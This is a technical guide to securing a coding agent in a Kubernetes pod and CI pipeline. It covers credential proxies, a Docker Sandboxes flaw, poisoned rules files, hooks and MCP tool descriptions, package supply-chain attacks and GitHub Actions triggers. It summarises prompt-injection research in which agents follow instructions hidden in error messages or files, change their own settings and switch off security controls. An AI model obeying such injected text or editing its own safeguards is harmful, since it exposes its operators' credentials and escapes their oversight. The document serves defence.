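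The checkout agent's network policy doesn't list the metadata address, so it should block that address, but the team should test this from the pod. Cloud providers also offer settings that keep the node's credentials away from pods. On some managed clusters, each pod gets its own identity from the metadata address instead of the node's credentials, so blocking the address would break the token exchange.

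The egress proxy also needs to block the metadata address, because a request sent through the proxy could return the credentials of the proxy's node.

### Repository tokens

The checkout agent has to push a branch and open a pull request. An organisation can issue a credential for this through a GitHub App, an identity it installs on chosen repositories. The program that launches the agent uses the app's private key to request a token, naming one repository and the permissions the agent needs. GitHub has long set these tokens to expire after one hour.

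For the checkout task, the token needs write access to the repository's contents and pull requests. It doesn't need GitHub's separate permission to change pipeline definitions. Write access to contents covers the whole repository, so GitHub's branch rules have to confine the agent to its own branch. The app's private key is more sensitive than any token because it can produce tokens for every repository where the app is installed. It should stay with the launcher, and the organisation should install the app only on repositories where agents work.

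For its sandboxes, Docker documents a quicker method that takes the GitHub token from the developer's logged-in command-line tool. The token stays outside the sandbox, but it carries the developer's permissions, and GitHub records the agent's work under the developer's name. That is tolerable for a personal project, but in an organisation it conflicts with CNCF's advice that an agent should have a unique identity and never borrow a developer's credentials.

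### Where the agent's secrets should be

A team can put a secret in the agent's environment, give the agent a short-lived token, or keep the secret in a credential proxy outside the sandbox.

| | Secret in the environment | Short-lived token | Credential proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What malicious code in the pod can take | The secret | The token | Nothing, if the proxy works |
| What it can do during the task | Anything the secret allows, from anywhere | Anything the token allows, from anywhere | Anything the proxy forwards, from the pod |
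| What it can do afterwards | The same, until someone revokes the secret | The same, until the token expires | Nothing |
| Main cost | Rotating secrets by hand | Setting up an issuer and renewals | Intercepting traffic and maintaining rules |

Attackers already look for secrets in environment variables. The security company CloudSEK uncovered a campaign in November 2026 that used a flaw in web servers to steal more than 50,000 credentials. According to The Geek's *Хакеры взломали 19 тысяч серверов и украли ключи доступа к ChatGPT*, the attacker's scripts collected environment variables and configuration files, and the stolen data included keys for AI services and tokens for Claude Code. Installing the patch doesn't protect secrets already taken, which work until they expire or someone revokes them, according to Clubic's *En dix jours, un pirate dérobe plus de 50 000 identifiants*.

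Coding agents also leak secrets without any attacker. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes an agent that reads a project's settings file to learn the name of a key. The key's value is then in the model's context and can end up in generated code, a test or a commit. Docker cites a finding by the security company GitGuardian that AI-assisted code leaks secrets at about twice the usual rate on public GitHub. Endor Labs' *Secrets in AI generated code* lists four ways an agent can leak a secret in one task. Only one leaves a trace in the repository, so scanning commits misses most of them. Docker and Endor Labs both sell products for this problem, but the mechanism is plausible whatever the exact rates are.

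A short lifetime gives limited protection to a credential that leaks in public. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) reports that Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University hid decoy keys in 300 container images on public registries. In the first round, on Docker Hub, the median AWS key was used after 51 seconds, and 93% were used within five minutes, well before a one-hour token would have expired.

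The keys for AI models were used differently. Someone tested the OpenAI keys soon after publication, and most then went unused for weeks. About a month after the last upload, one key received 143 requests in under 24 hours, which emptied the account. A token that expired after an hour would have prevented this.

Narrow permissions worked better than either. In the second round, the researchers restricted the permissions of some OpenAI and Anthropic keys, and nobody spent money with any of them. But the bots were looking for keys they could profit from, and an attacker targeting a particular company might still use a restricted one.

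### How a credential proxy works

According to Docker, the agent sends its request with a placeholder, and Docker's proxy overwrites it with the real credential before forwarding the request. The developer stores the credential on the host machine. The kit, which is the packaged configuration for a particular agent, specifies which outgoing requests to match and which header to write.

Khan (2026) reports a test of this in *Docker sandbox isolation story*. An agent spent five minutes repairing a broken Kubernetes deployment and made dozens of authenticated calls to Anthropic's API, but a search of its environment for keys and tokens found nothing. Logins can work the same way. According to the University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI*, when a user signs in to Claude from inside a sandbox, the session token is stored on the host, so a compromised sandbox can't leak it.

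A proxy can also choose a credential for each sandbox. In one of Cloudflare's examples, the proxy looks up a key by the sandbox's identifier, so two agents that call the same code host get different permissions. Cloudflare, which sells this kind of proxy, describes it as close to ideal but acknowledges that intercepting all of a sandbox's traffic efficiently is difficult.

Overwriting the header also narrows the gap that domain allowlists leave. If the proxy always inserts the company's credential, requests to an allowed site can't use anyone else's account.

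### The confused deputy and shared identities

A credential proxy can be tricked into misusing its permissions. This is known as the confused deputy problem. In the classic example, a user who lacks permission to write to a company's billing file names it as the output file for a compiler that has permission. Similarly, a poisoned library in the checkout pod can send the code host a request that matches the proxy's rule, and the proxy adds the credential.

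The remedy is for the proxy to check what a request would do as well as where it is going. For the checkout agent, the proxy could add the repository token only to requests for the checkout repository. It could also block requests to change the repository's settings, even if the token allowed them.

Proxies can also make it harder to tell which agent made a request. Docker's *Manage credentials* says that service secrets are global by default, so every sandbox on the machine uses the same key unless the developer assigns a key to a particular sandbox. The provider's logs then show the same customer for every agent's calls. Separate keys for each agent solve this where the provider offers them. Otherwise the proxy has to log which sandbox sent each request.

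A shared identity can hide credential theft. In April 2026 Daytona, a company that hosts sandboxes, fixed a flaw that let code with administrator rights in a sandbox steal the credential a user had connected with. That credential had all the permissions of the account that launched the sandbox, including access to the organisation's other sandboxes. Daytona (2026) wrote that its use would look like ordinary activity in the audit logs, because the API treated it as such. A credential valid only for that one sandbox would have limited what a thief could reach and made any use elsewhere stand out.

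### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

Peyton Kennedy found a flaw in Docker Sandboxes, CVE-2026-136998, that shows how a proxy can leak the keys it protects. According to Kennedy's Endor Labs advisory, *CVE-2026-136998* (30 November 2026), a developer's single approval of a kit also covered its later versions.

Version 0.43.0 had introduced a consent step on 15 September. When a developer approved a kit's request for a credential, Docker stored a binding, which recorded the approved service and domains. But according to The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026), the proxy checked only that a binding existed for the service, not which domains it listed, and then sent the key to whatever domains the current kit named.

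Kennedy approved a kit whose only destination was Anthropic's API, then replaced it with a version that pointed to a test server. The next sandbox started without a consent prompt, and the proxy sent the dummy key to the test server in readable form. The approval stayed in force even after the original sandbox was deleted. Two other safeguards worked. A kit couldn't pass itself off as one of Docker's built-in agents, and the consent prompt defaulted to refusal.

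The network rules and logs would not have helped much. Kennedy found that a new version of a kit could add its own server to the sandbox's allowlist without asking the developer. The log recorded an allowed connection but not that the proxy had added a key to it. Because secrets are global by default, every other sandbox on the machine would also be using the stolen key.

Kennedy first scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, then lowered it to 8.2 because the malicious kit is a file that the developer fetches, not a service that an attacker reaches over the network. Under a newer version of the scoring system, Kennedy gives it 6.9 and Docker 5.6. They disagree about whether to count harm to the account behind the stolen key. That harm is the main concern for a company whose GitHub token can write to its repositories, so 6.9 is the better guide.

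Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026) reproduces Docker's description, according to which an attack requires the developer to have approved the service earlier and then launched the modified kit. Teams that update kits automatically would meet both conditions without noticing. Nobody has reported an attack, and Kennedy tested only the local product. It is unclear whether Docker's cloud sandboxes, which store secrets separately, ever had the same fault.

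Docker had already begun to tighten these rules. Since version 0.51.0, released on 3 November, the proxy has ignored custom secrets with no destination, according to Docker's release notes. Version 0.55.0 enforces the approved destinations and treats a binding with no approved destinations as missing, according to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*. PCQuest advises users to upgrade, review their kits' permissions and replace any key that may have leaked. Anyone who updated a third-party kit while running an affected version should replace the keys it used, since the log can't show whether they left the machine.

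*Docker Sandboxes* on stack.watch lists two earlier flaws in the same proxy for October 2026. The first let code in the sandbox add its own credential in a second header, which the proxy forwarded along with the real one. Some services might then log the request in to the attacker's account, which overwriting the header should prevent. In the second, changing the capitalization of a hostname stopped the proxy from masking login tokens, so they could reach the sandbox.

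A team that builds its own proxy can make the same mistakes. The list of destinations should come from whoever owns the secret, not from the agent's configuration, which is where Docker's kits got it. The team can test this by approving a destination, changing it in the agent's configuration and checking that the proxy refuses the new one. The log should record every request to which the proxy adds a credential, along with the credential's name.

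### Credentials for the checkout agent

For the checkout agent, a mixture of designs works best:

| The agent needs | Credential | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| To push one branch and open a pull request | GitHub App token for the checkout repository | Proxy |
| The model's API | Key for this agent only, with a spending limit | Proxy |
| Packages | Read-only account on the internal mirror | Proxy |
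| The test database | Password created and deleted with the database | Pod |
| The Kubernetes API | None | Nowhere |

The database password can stay in the pod because it only gives access to a temporary database of made-up orders. Putting it behind a proxy would add work without protecting anything.

### Misuse, coarse permissions and long tasks

Hiding a credential from an agent doesn't stop it from misusing the access the credential gives. Jake Gold, an infrastructure engineer who lets coding agents use production secrets, writes in *I trust my coding agents with production secrets now* (2026) that an agent with an administrator's command line on a server can delete everything even if it never sees the login key. Gold concedes that a proxy can limit access, make it easier to revoke and record what the agent did.

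Gold is right about this, which is a reason to spend more effort on narrow permissions than on hiding keys. The rest of the argument is less convincing. Gold accepts the risk because newer models are harder to trick and because broad access lets agents investigate and fix outages quickly. But Gold accepts it only for agents working on a trusted codebase, and calls opening a random GitHub project with the same access a very bad idea. The checkout agent runs code from outside libraries, so it falls between these two cases. Resistance to trickery also wouldn't have prevented the PocketOS deletion, which involved no attacker.

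Even with its narrow token, a hijacked checkout agent can push harmful code to its branch, and only pull request review can catch that. It can also waste the whole model budget on other work.

Some services issue only tokens with broad permissions, like the token used in the PocketOS deletion. Cloudflare suggests adding the missing restrictions in a proxy, which could, for instance, forward requests that read data and refuse those that delete it. This works, but the team has to know the provider's interface well and revise the rules when it changes. A list of permitted requests is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because it blocks any new way to delete a database until someone permits it. If the team can't write such a list, it should create a separate account with the provider that contains only test systems.

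An agent that works for three hours with a one-hour repository token won't be able to push its changes at the end unless something renews the token. Git can run a helper program that requests a new token for each push, or a proxy can renew the token without involving the agent.

Automatic renewal also removes some of the protection, because an attacker who controls the running agent benefits from every renewal. The one-hour limit then matters only for copies of the credential taken elsewhere. The launcher should set a time limit for the whole task, refuse renewals after that and delete the pod. Kubernetes can enforce the last step with a deadline in the pod's settings. A generous limit, such as four hours for the checkout test, would rarely interrupt legitimate work, and an agent still running by then probably needs a person to look at it.

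## Instruction files, tools and packages that steer an agent

Isolation, network rules and narrow credentials limit the harm the checkout agent can do, but what it attempts depends on the text and code that reach it through instruction files, tools and packages. An attacker who changes one of these can redirect the agent without changing the developer's request.

### Files that load or run at startup

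When a session starts, the harness looks for configuration files in the project folder and the user's home folder. Some contain only text for the model, and others contain commands that the computer runs.

| File | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Rules file | `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md`, `.cursorrules` | The harness adds the text to the prompt |
| Hook | An entry in `.claude/settings.json` | The harness runs a shell command on an event, such as a new prompt |
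| MCP settings | A list of local servers | The harness runs the command that starts each server |
| Skill | A folder with a `SKILL.md` file, sometimes with scripts | The model gets the instructions when a task calls for them, and the scripts may run |
| Editor extension | The Claude Code extension | The editor runs the extension's code as it loads |
| Editor or package manager settings | `.vscode` folder, `package.json` | A command may run when someone opens the folder, installs libraries or runs tests |

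The harness or editor starts hooks and MCP servers directly rather than through the sandboxed shell tool, so on a laptop they tend to run outside the sandbox with all the user's rights. Because the model isn't involved at that point, a planted hook runs no matter how well the model resists injected instructions.

Most tools ask the user once whether to trust a folder, but developers click through the question without reading it, according to *Config Files That Run Code* by the security company SafeDep. Its example is a commit from the Miasma worm, malware that spreads itself between repositories. The commit, whose title described a dependency update, added six files. Five existed only to launch the sixth, which stole cloud, Kubernetes and GitHub credentials. Across the whole campaign, the attackers used seven kinds of configuration file, for Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor, VS Code and three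 package managers, each containing one short, ordinary-looking command. SafeDep counted 121 affected repositories. The malware uploaded what it stole to public GitHub repositories, so an allowlist that covers all of github.com would permit the uploads.

### How one change reaches later sessions

Suppose the checkout agent follows an injected instruction in a library's test output and adds a line to the repository's `AGENTS.md`. The line stays there even after someone fixes the library. The next agent that works on the branch loads it at startup as part of its standing instructions, with no sign of where it came from. Once the branch is merged, every colleague's agent loads it too. A hook added the same way doesn't need a model to follow it, and NVIDIA warns that a hook in a Git repository can affect everyone who clones it.

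Agents generally don't check whether anyone has tampered with these files. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), which tests general-purpose agents, traces a class of attacks to plain files with no integrity checks. In one group of test cases, a skill edits the agent's configuration to turn off security controls, and the change lasts because the agent reloads the file each time it starts.

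Memory files, where an agent keeps notes between sessions, have the same weakness. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested two agent systems with four models and found that a model may refuse a malicious instruction but leave it in memory, where a later session or a weaker model can follow it. Some agents cleaned up their memory after an attack, while others moved the risky instruction to a more trusted file. In *MemHarmBench* (2026), injected instructions that stayed in memory redirected later decisions in 59% to 76% of eligible cases, depending on the agent and model.

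According to the security company Snyk, an npm worm first used Claude Code's settings file on 29 April 2026. In the wave that followed in May, the worm copied itself into the `.claude` folder. Those copies remain after the user uninstalls the infected package, according to Security Boulevard (2026).

The checkout pod avoids most of this because its files are deleted with it. The branch survives, though, and so would any memory kept on a persistent volume. A short repair task doesn't need memory, so the simplest choice is not to give the agent any.

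### NVIDIA's two file controls

NVIDIA's red team has two mandatory rules about writing files. The first is that the operating system must stop the agent from writing outside its workspace. This protects the shell startup files and Git settings mentioned earlier, as well as the user's own program folder, where a fake `python` or `node` could run in place of the real one. The user may approve other writes outside the workspace, but a company-wide policy should block writes to these sensitive paths even if the user approves them.

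The second rule bars the agent from changing its configuration files anywhere, including inside the workspace, where it can otherwise write freely. The red team allows no exceptions through approval prompts, so any change requires a person to edit the file directly.

Checks in the harness can't enforce either rule. The harness can inspect a command before it starts, but not what a program launched by that command does, so an agent that isn't allowed to edit `AGENTS.md` could still run a script that edits it.

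The ban on configuration changes has little downside. It stops agents from saving their own lessons as skills, but those skills seem to be of little use. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which skills curated by people raised success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered them by 1.3 points.

In an October case, the security company Forever Security found a hostile `AGENTS.md` in a customer's Downloads folder, written to look like engineering guidelines. According to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), it directed Codex to change its machine-wide settings, add an MCP server and install a malicious package. Forever's own product blocked the package. When the researchers reproduced the attack in isolation, Codex ran the program named in the file in more than 90% of attempts.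 They also tested Claude Code with a similar file. It changed its own settings in about half of the tests and sent its traffic to the researchers' server, exposing the login token. A ban on configuration writes would have stopped the settings changes in both cases, but not necessarily the package installation.

Neither rule helps if a file is already poisoned when the agent clones the repository, so NVIDIA also advises sandboxing the whole editor and everything it starts, including hooks, skills, MCP startup scripts and tool calls. This is awkward on a laptop, because the developer also uses the editor for everything else. It takes little extra work in a cluster, because the checkout agent's harness runs inside the pod. Its hooks and MCP servers therefore run there too, and they can reach no more than the agent can.

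Two gaps remain in the pod settings from the isolation section. The home folder is writable, so the agent can change any settings stored there until the pod disappears. The team should put the settings that matter in the image, which the agent can't alter, if the harness supports this. The repository is also writable, so something outside the pod has to check the branch:

```sh
# The launcher runs this outside the pod after the agent has pushed.
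# The script fails if any listed file changed on the agent's branch.
set -e
git fetch --quiet origin main agent/fix-checkout-test
git diff --quiet origin/main...origin/agent/fix-checkout-test -- \
  ':(icase)*AGENTS*.md' ':(icase)*CLAUDE*.md' ':(icase)*GEMINI*.md' \
  ':(icase)*SKILL.md'   ':(icase)*.mcp.json' \
  ':(icase)*.claude*'   ':(icase)*.codex*'   ':(icase)*.cursor*' \
  ':(icase)*.gemini*'   ':(icase)*.vscode*'  ':(icase)*.github*'
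```

The list should cover every tool the company's developers use, whichever agent made the change. The checkout agent may ignore a `.cursorrules` file that still steers a colleague's editor. The list leaves out `package.json` because the agent has to edit it to update a library. That file can also hold commands that npm runs, so a reviewer needs to read any change to those commands.

### MCP servers and tool descriptions

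Each tool on an MCP server has a name, a description and a list of inputs. *MCPTox* (2025) explains that this text enters the model's prompt when the server registers, before the model calls any tool. *MCPXKIT* (2025) found that models choose tools largely by their descriptions, whatever the tools do, and that one tool's description can change how a model uses another.

In tool poisoning, an attacker writes a tool's description so that an unwanted action looks like a normal step in using the tool. According to *MCP-ITP* (2026), ordinary injection text works far less well in a description than in a tool's results, so attackers have to adapt it. Results are probably the bigger problem for a coding agent, because even a legitimate server that fetches issues or logs will pass on whatever strangers wrote in them.

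A local MCP server is also a program, and an attacker can take over its releases. On 9 September someone used a maintainer's account to publish a malicious version of an MCP server called dforge-mcp, which stayed the latest version for almost 36 minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports that the malicious code ran when the server started, not when the user installed it. The release had a valid provenance certificate because the project's real pipeline had built it from source code that the attacker had changed. Endor Labs analysed an npm worm that installs its own rogue MCP server in Claude Code, Cursor and other coding tools and then uses it for prompt injection.

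A gateway is a proxy between agents and MCP servers. Agentgateway, which CNCF lists, authenticates each caller, restricts which tools the caller may use, filters content and records the calls. If the platform team also fixes the version of each server, a new release can't change a tool's description unnoticed. The Docker kit flaw, where one approval also covered later versions, shows why each approval has to be for a specific version.

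A gateway can't filter traffic from a server that the harness starts inside the pod, because that server communicates directly with the agent. Pinning a server's version doesn't help if that version is already harmful. If an outside company hosts the server, the customer can pin only its address, and the operator can change the tools at any time. A careful team would store the approved tool descriptions and have the gateway refuse a server whose descriptions differ. An allowlist can't detect instructions in an approved tool's results, and CNCF says that scanning MCP servers for poisoned tools still depends on vendors' products.

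The checkout agent can do its whole job with a shell and Git, so it shouldn't have any MCP servers.

### Invented names and compromised releases

Models sometimes generate an import for a package that doesn't exist, and an attacker who guesses the name can publish a malicious package under it. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a more deliberate version, in which an attacker hides text in a shared rules file so that the agent imports the attacker's package instead of a popular one. In tests covering eight agent frameworks and 13 models, the text also worked on agents and models that the researchers had not used to write it. Existing injection detectors either missed most of the poisoned files or flagged many harmless ones.

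Jiang and colleagues describe a campaign in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills entered one agent marketplace and stole API keys, browser logins and cryptocurrency wallets. Teams that download rules files and skills from strangers should therefore review them as they would review code.

A compromised release of a genuine package is harder to spot, and several recent compromises used or targeted coding agents. Kurmi (2025) calls the attack on Nx, a popular build tool, the first documented case of malware that used AI command-line tools already on the victim's machine to search for secrets.

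| Release | Time available | What it did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nx, August 2025 | Just over 5 hours | Stole keys and tokens, with help from installed AI agents | Kurmi |
| Cline, a coding agent, February 2026 | About 8 hours | Installed another agent, OpenClaw, without permission | The Hacker News (2026) |
| dforge-mcp, September 2026 | About 36 minutes | Opened a remote shell | Infosecurity Magazine |
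| Tensorlake's development kit, October 2026 | Detected after about 11 minutes | Stole credentials and tried to spread | Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) |
| Claude Code extension, October 2026 | About 11 hours | Planted a backdoor | Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) |

The last case affected at most 5,000 people. On 29 October somebody uploaded tampered copies of the extension to Cursor's marketplace under Anthropic's verified account. Cursor updates extensions automatically unless the user turns this off. The code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It added the attacker's login key to the machine, tried to open a tunnel back to the machine, and sent out the names, but not the values, of environment variables that looked like secrets.

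Phorion, the security firm that analysed it, found that the tunnel kept running after the editor closed. On most Mac and Windows machines the attacker still couldn't log in, because the extension lacked the administrator rights needed to switch on the login service. Updating the extension doesn't remove the planted files. An Anthropic employee said that neither the company's systems nor its staff's laptops had been breached, and as of 2 November nobody had explained how the upload happened. A sandbox around the whole editor that blocked writes outside the workspace would have kept the key and the startup files off the machine.

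Tensorlake sells isolated environments for AI agents, but its kit was infected through an installation script. That script runs on the developer's own machine, outside those environments. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says that revoking a stolen token could, under some conditions, trigger code designed to wipe the victim's home directory. Disconnecting an infected machine before revoking its tokens is therefore safer.

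Cleaning up completely is also difficult. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that in May an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of web development libraries, within six minutes. The code ran on build machines at Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says the company replaced the credentials it believed the malware had reached, but missed one. Three days later an attacker used that credential to copy all of the company's repositories, then demanded a ransom, which Grafana refused to pay. The checkout pod holds one throwaway database password, so very few credentials would need replacing after a similar attack there.

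### Lockfiles, mirrors and waiting periods

A lockfile records the exact version and fingerprint of every package a project uses, including indirect dependencies. An agent that installs strictly from the lockfile won't pick up a malicious release published after the lockfile was written. This doesn't help if the lockfile already contains the malicious version, so the company that investigated dforge-mcp treats any lockfile listing that version as a warning sign. It also doesn't help if the agent can rewrite the lockfile. Reviewers seldom read lockfile changes closely because a single update can touch thousands of lines, so it is better for a separate job to generate the new lockfile after a person has approved the package.

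The internal mirror that Thakker recommends for preventing data leaks also helps here. If it serves only approved packages, any attempt to install a package with an invented name fails. However, someone has to review requests for new packages, and the agent waits until they do. The mirror also needs the protections described earlier, because data can leak through a package cache.

A waiting period means that nobody installs a release until it has been public for some time. A one-day wait would have kept out every release in the table above. Security firms scan new packages as they appear and caught the Tensorlake release within minutes, so the measure doesn't rely on other companies getting infected first. But the table lists attacks that people discovered quickly, and a patient attacker could hide for longer. The wait also delays urgent security fixes, so the team needs a way to approve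 exceptions. Even so, I expect this measure to give most teams the most benefit for the least work.

Package managers can also block install scripts. This would have stopped the Tensorlake malware, which ran during installation, but not the dforge-mcp malware, which ran at launch. Some legitimate packages need install scripts to compile parts of themselves, so the team has to allow those packages by name.

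All these measures should cover the coding agent as well as the project's libraries. Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software* advises companies to treat assistants, editors, extensions and MCP servers as part of the software supply chain and to control their updates. The checkout agent's image should therefore contain a fixed version of the harness. An image build that fetched the newest Cline during those eight hours in February would have included the unauthorized release for every later task.

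### Tests with poisoned repositories

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, planted malicious code in 20 real open-source repositories and ran Codex on them 1,920 times with GPT-5.4. The code sat in a build or test file and tried to send a system file to a server the researchers controlled. They varied the task, the wording of the request and the rules the agent had. They counted an attack as successful if the server received the file.

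| Task | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

When asked to run tests, the agent tended to execute the files without judging them and rarely warned the user. In the checkout task, the agent has to run the failing test to fix it, so if the malicious code is in that test's setup, the risk is probably closer to the top row, even though the checkout row looks the safest. A developer who ran the same tests by hand would also have triggered the code, so the result reflects the danger of running untrusted code as much as any weakness in the model.

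Adding security rules made the agent warn more often but didn't significantly reduce successful attacks, often because the warning came after the code had run. In a smaller comparison, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 resisted the attacks best. The researchers let the agents act without approval and didn't test network limits. The checkout agent's egress rules would block this attack, since its proxy refuses connections to unknown servers.

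In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that use instructions instead of code. The attacker controls one running component, such as a backend service or test harness, and hides instructions in its error messages. Ten such attacks succeeded in 94.8% of 3,000 trials with five models in a simple research harness. The rates were lower against commercial products, at 61.3% for Codex and 58.7% for Claude Code. These products resisted many attacks that named a sensitive command, but several worked after the researchers reworded them as ordinary troubleshooting advice.

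The researchers also put identical text in three places, using the research harness:

| Where the text appeared | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A file in the project | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| A log | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| An error message caused by the agent's own action | 93.3% | 97.8% |

This is a problem for the checkout agent, whose main source of information is the failing test's output. A filter that examines only repository files would miss the most effective route. Models released since both studies may do better, but a team can't rely on this.

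### Text the agent has to read

The agent has to act on error messages, and telling it to be careful with them isn't enough. Fu and colleagues found that general warnings in the prompt barely helped. They also found that explicit bans on certain operations cut attacks substantially but led agents to refuse legitimate work. Hostile text will therefore sometimes get through, and the controls that matter then are those that don't depend on the model.

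*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared a one-page rules file with such a control, a filter that blocked forbidden requests to a test service. Agents attempted something forbidden in five of the 90 steps run behind the filter, three without the rules file and two with it, and the filter blocked every forbidden request. The attempts were too rare to show whether the rules file changed the agents' behaviour, and an error in the test script prevented Dhuri from measuring its effect at most of these boundaries. With the file, Codex's score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7% because it followed one of the file's general rules where the task asked for something else. The other three agents' scores barely changed.

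Dhuri also planted a recommendation for an invented package, and agents adopted it in only one of 45 runs. Crude attempts like this often fail, but a determined attacker can do much better, as Wang and colleagues did with carefully optimised text.

A rules file is still useful for telling the checkout agent how to run the tests. A rule such as "never contact outside servers" belongs in the network policy, which enforces it even when the model doesn't follow it.

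## Agents in build and release pipelines

The shop could also run the checkout agent in its build pipeline, where it would start automatically when the test fails. This is riskier than running it in its own pod, because outsiders can start some pipeline jobs just by opening an issue or a pull request, and the same pipeline often holds the keys for publishing software. GitHub Actions is a useful example because GitHub tightened several of its defaults in 2026 after a series of attacks.

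In GitHub Actions, a workflow is a file in the repository that lists jobs and the events, or triggers, that start them. Each job runs its steps on a runner, usually a new virtual machine that GitHub supplies. Many steps are actions, which are programs that other people publish.

### What a pipeline job holds

A job can receive stored secrets, such as a cloud key or the key for publishing a package. It also gets a job token, which GitHub creates to let it act on the repository. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), everything on the runner shares one trust domain by default, so an agent there can read credentials that other programs keep in environment variables and settings files. This is convenient for a fixed build script but dangerous for an agent, which can follow instructions in text written by strangers. Houwing (2026) notes in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows*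 that masking secrets in the logs does little against hostile code, which can print them in another form.

Attackers look for such jobs in bulk. *GitHubに広範なサプライチェーン攻撃 500以上の不正PRで認証情報取得に成功した例も* (三木, 2026) reports that a campaign that began on 11 March 2026 sent more than 500 malicious pull requests from six accounts, over 475 of them within 26 hours. Most of the targeted projects had already restricted their workflows, and the security company Wiz put the success rate below 10%, but that could still mean nearly 50 successful attacks.

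Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that in a larger campaign in November, an attacker used stolen GitHub credentials, rather than a weak workflow, to push malicious code into tens of thousands of repositories. In more than 1,800 of them, the code ran and sent pipeline secrets and cloud credentials to the attacker. Rules about outsiders don't stop an attacker who already has write access, but such an attacker can steal much less from a repository with no stored secrets.

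### Which triggers run with secrets

The table below compares the main triggers for a public repository. The token column shows the broadest permissions a workflow can get, since its author can always request fewer.

| Trigger | Who can cause it | Secrets | Job token | Main branch's cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `pull_request` from a fork | Anyone, subject to approval rules | No | Read-only | Read-only |
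| `pull_request_target` | Anyone, where a policy allows it | Yes | Can write | Read-only |
| `issues`, `issue_comment` | Anyone | Yes | Can write | Read-only |
| `workflow_run` after a fork's pull request | Anyone, indirectly | Yes | Can write | Read-only |
| `push`, `schedule`, `workflow_dispatch` | Collaborators, or a timer | Yes | Can write | Read and write |

A fork is a copy of a repository under someone else's account, and outsiders normally propose changes from one. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains why the first two rows differ so much. GitHub withholds the secrets from a `pull_request` workflow because it runs the outsider's version of the code and even of the workflow file, whereas a `pull_request_target` workflow receives them because it runs the project's own version. This becomes dangerous when the workflow then fetches and runs the outsider's code, for example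 to test it against a private package registry. Security researchers call this a "pwn request".

GitHub has closed off much of this over the past year:

- Since 8 December 2025, `pull_request_target` has always used the workflow file from the default branch. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) gives the reason, which is that old branches could still contain vulnerable workflows.
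- Version 7 of the standard checkout action, which GitHub (2026) released on 18 June, refuses to fetch a fork's code in the most common pwn-request patterns.
- From 2 December 2026, a default policy blocks `pull_request_target` in public repositories unless another policy allows it. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) moved the date back by a month and scheduled two trial blocks of two hours each in November.

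The block doesn't apply to private repositories. The checkout action's refusal doesn't cover workflows that start on a comment or that fetch the code with a Git command.

These changes mostly concern code from a fork, but an attacker can steer an agent with only the text of an issue. A workflow that starts on a new issue still runs with whatever secrets its author has given it. A trusted trigger doesn't remove the risk, because a nightly agent that sorts all open issues starts on `schedule` and can get secrets and a writable cache, even though strangers wrote much of what it reads. The table therefore shows who can start a job, but not who can influence the agent inside it.

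The fork limits also don't apply to the checkout agent, because it pushes to a branch in the shop's own repository. When that branch becomes a pull request, the test job gets any secret that the workflow file references, so the test workflow shouldn't reference any. The agent also mustn't be able to edit workflow files, since a `pull_request` job uses the version of the workflow file in the pull request.

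According to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*, anyone with write access can trigger workflows by default. That includes bots. Administrators can add rules about who and what may start workflows. For example, GitHub (2026) suggests limiting manual starts to maintainers.

### The job token and the shared cache

The job token's default permissions depend on the repository's age. According to Houwing, the token could originally write to almost everything in the repository, and GitHub made it read-only by default in February 2023, but only for new organisations and repositories. Older repositories keep the broad default until someone changes the setting. If the checkout repository dates from 2020, an agent job with no `permissions` line may be able to push code.

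GitHub Actions workflows could approve pull requests, which was enough to satisfy a rule requiring an approval. In 2022 GitHub added a setting to prevent this but initially left approval enabled by default. Teams should check the setting before running an agent in the pipeline, because if approval is enabled, an agent with the job token could approve a pull request that another account opened.

A read-only token doesn't contain a job completely, because jobs also share a cache, where builds save downloaded libraries and compiled files to speed up later builds. Houwing credits the researcher Adnan Khan with showing in 2024 that a workflow with a read-only token and no secrets could attack a release workflow by planting files in the cache. The release job restores and runs those files, which gives the attacker access to its secrets.

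Attackers used this method that December against Ultralytics, a popular computer vision library. They opened a pull request from a branch with a malicious name, which a workflow inserted into a shell command. That gave them control of a build job, which they used to poison the cache. The release workflow restored that cache and built two releases that contained a cryptocurrency miner. The attackers uploaded two more releases themselves, with a publishing token that nobody had revoked.

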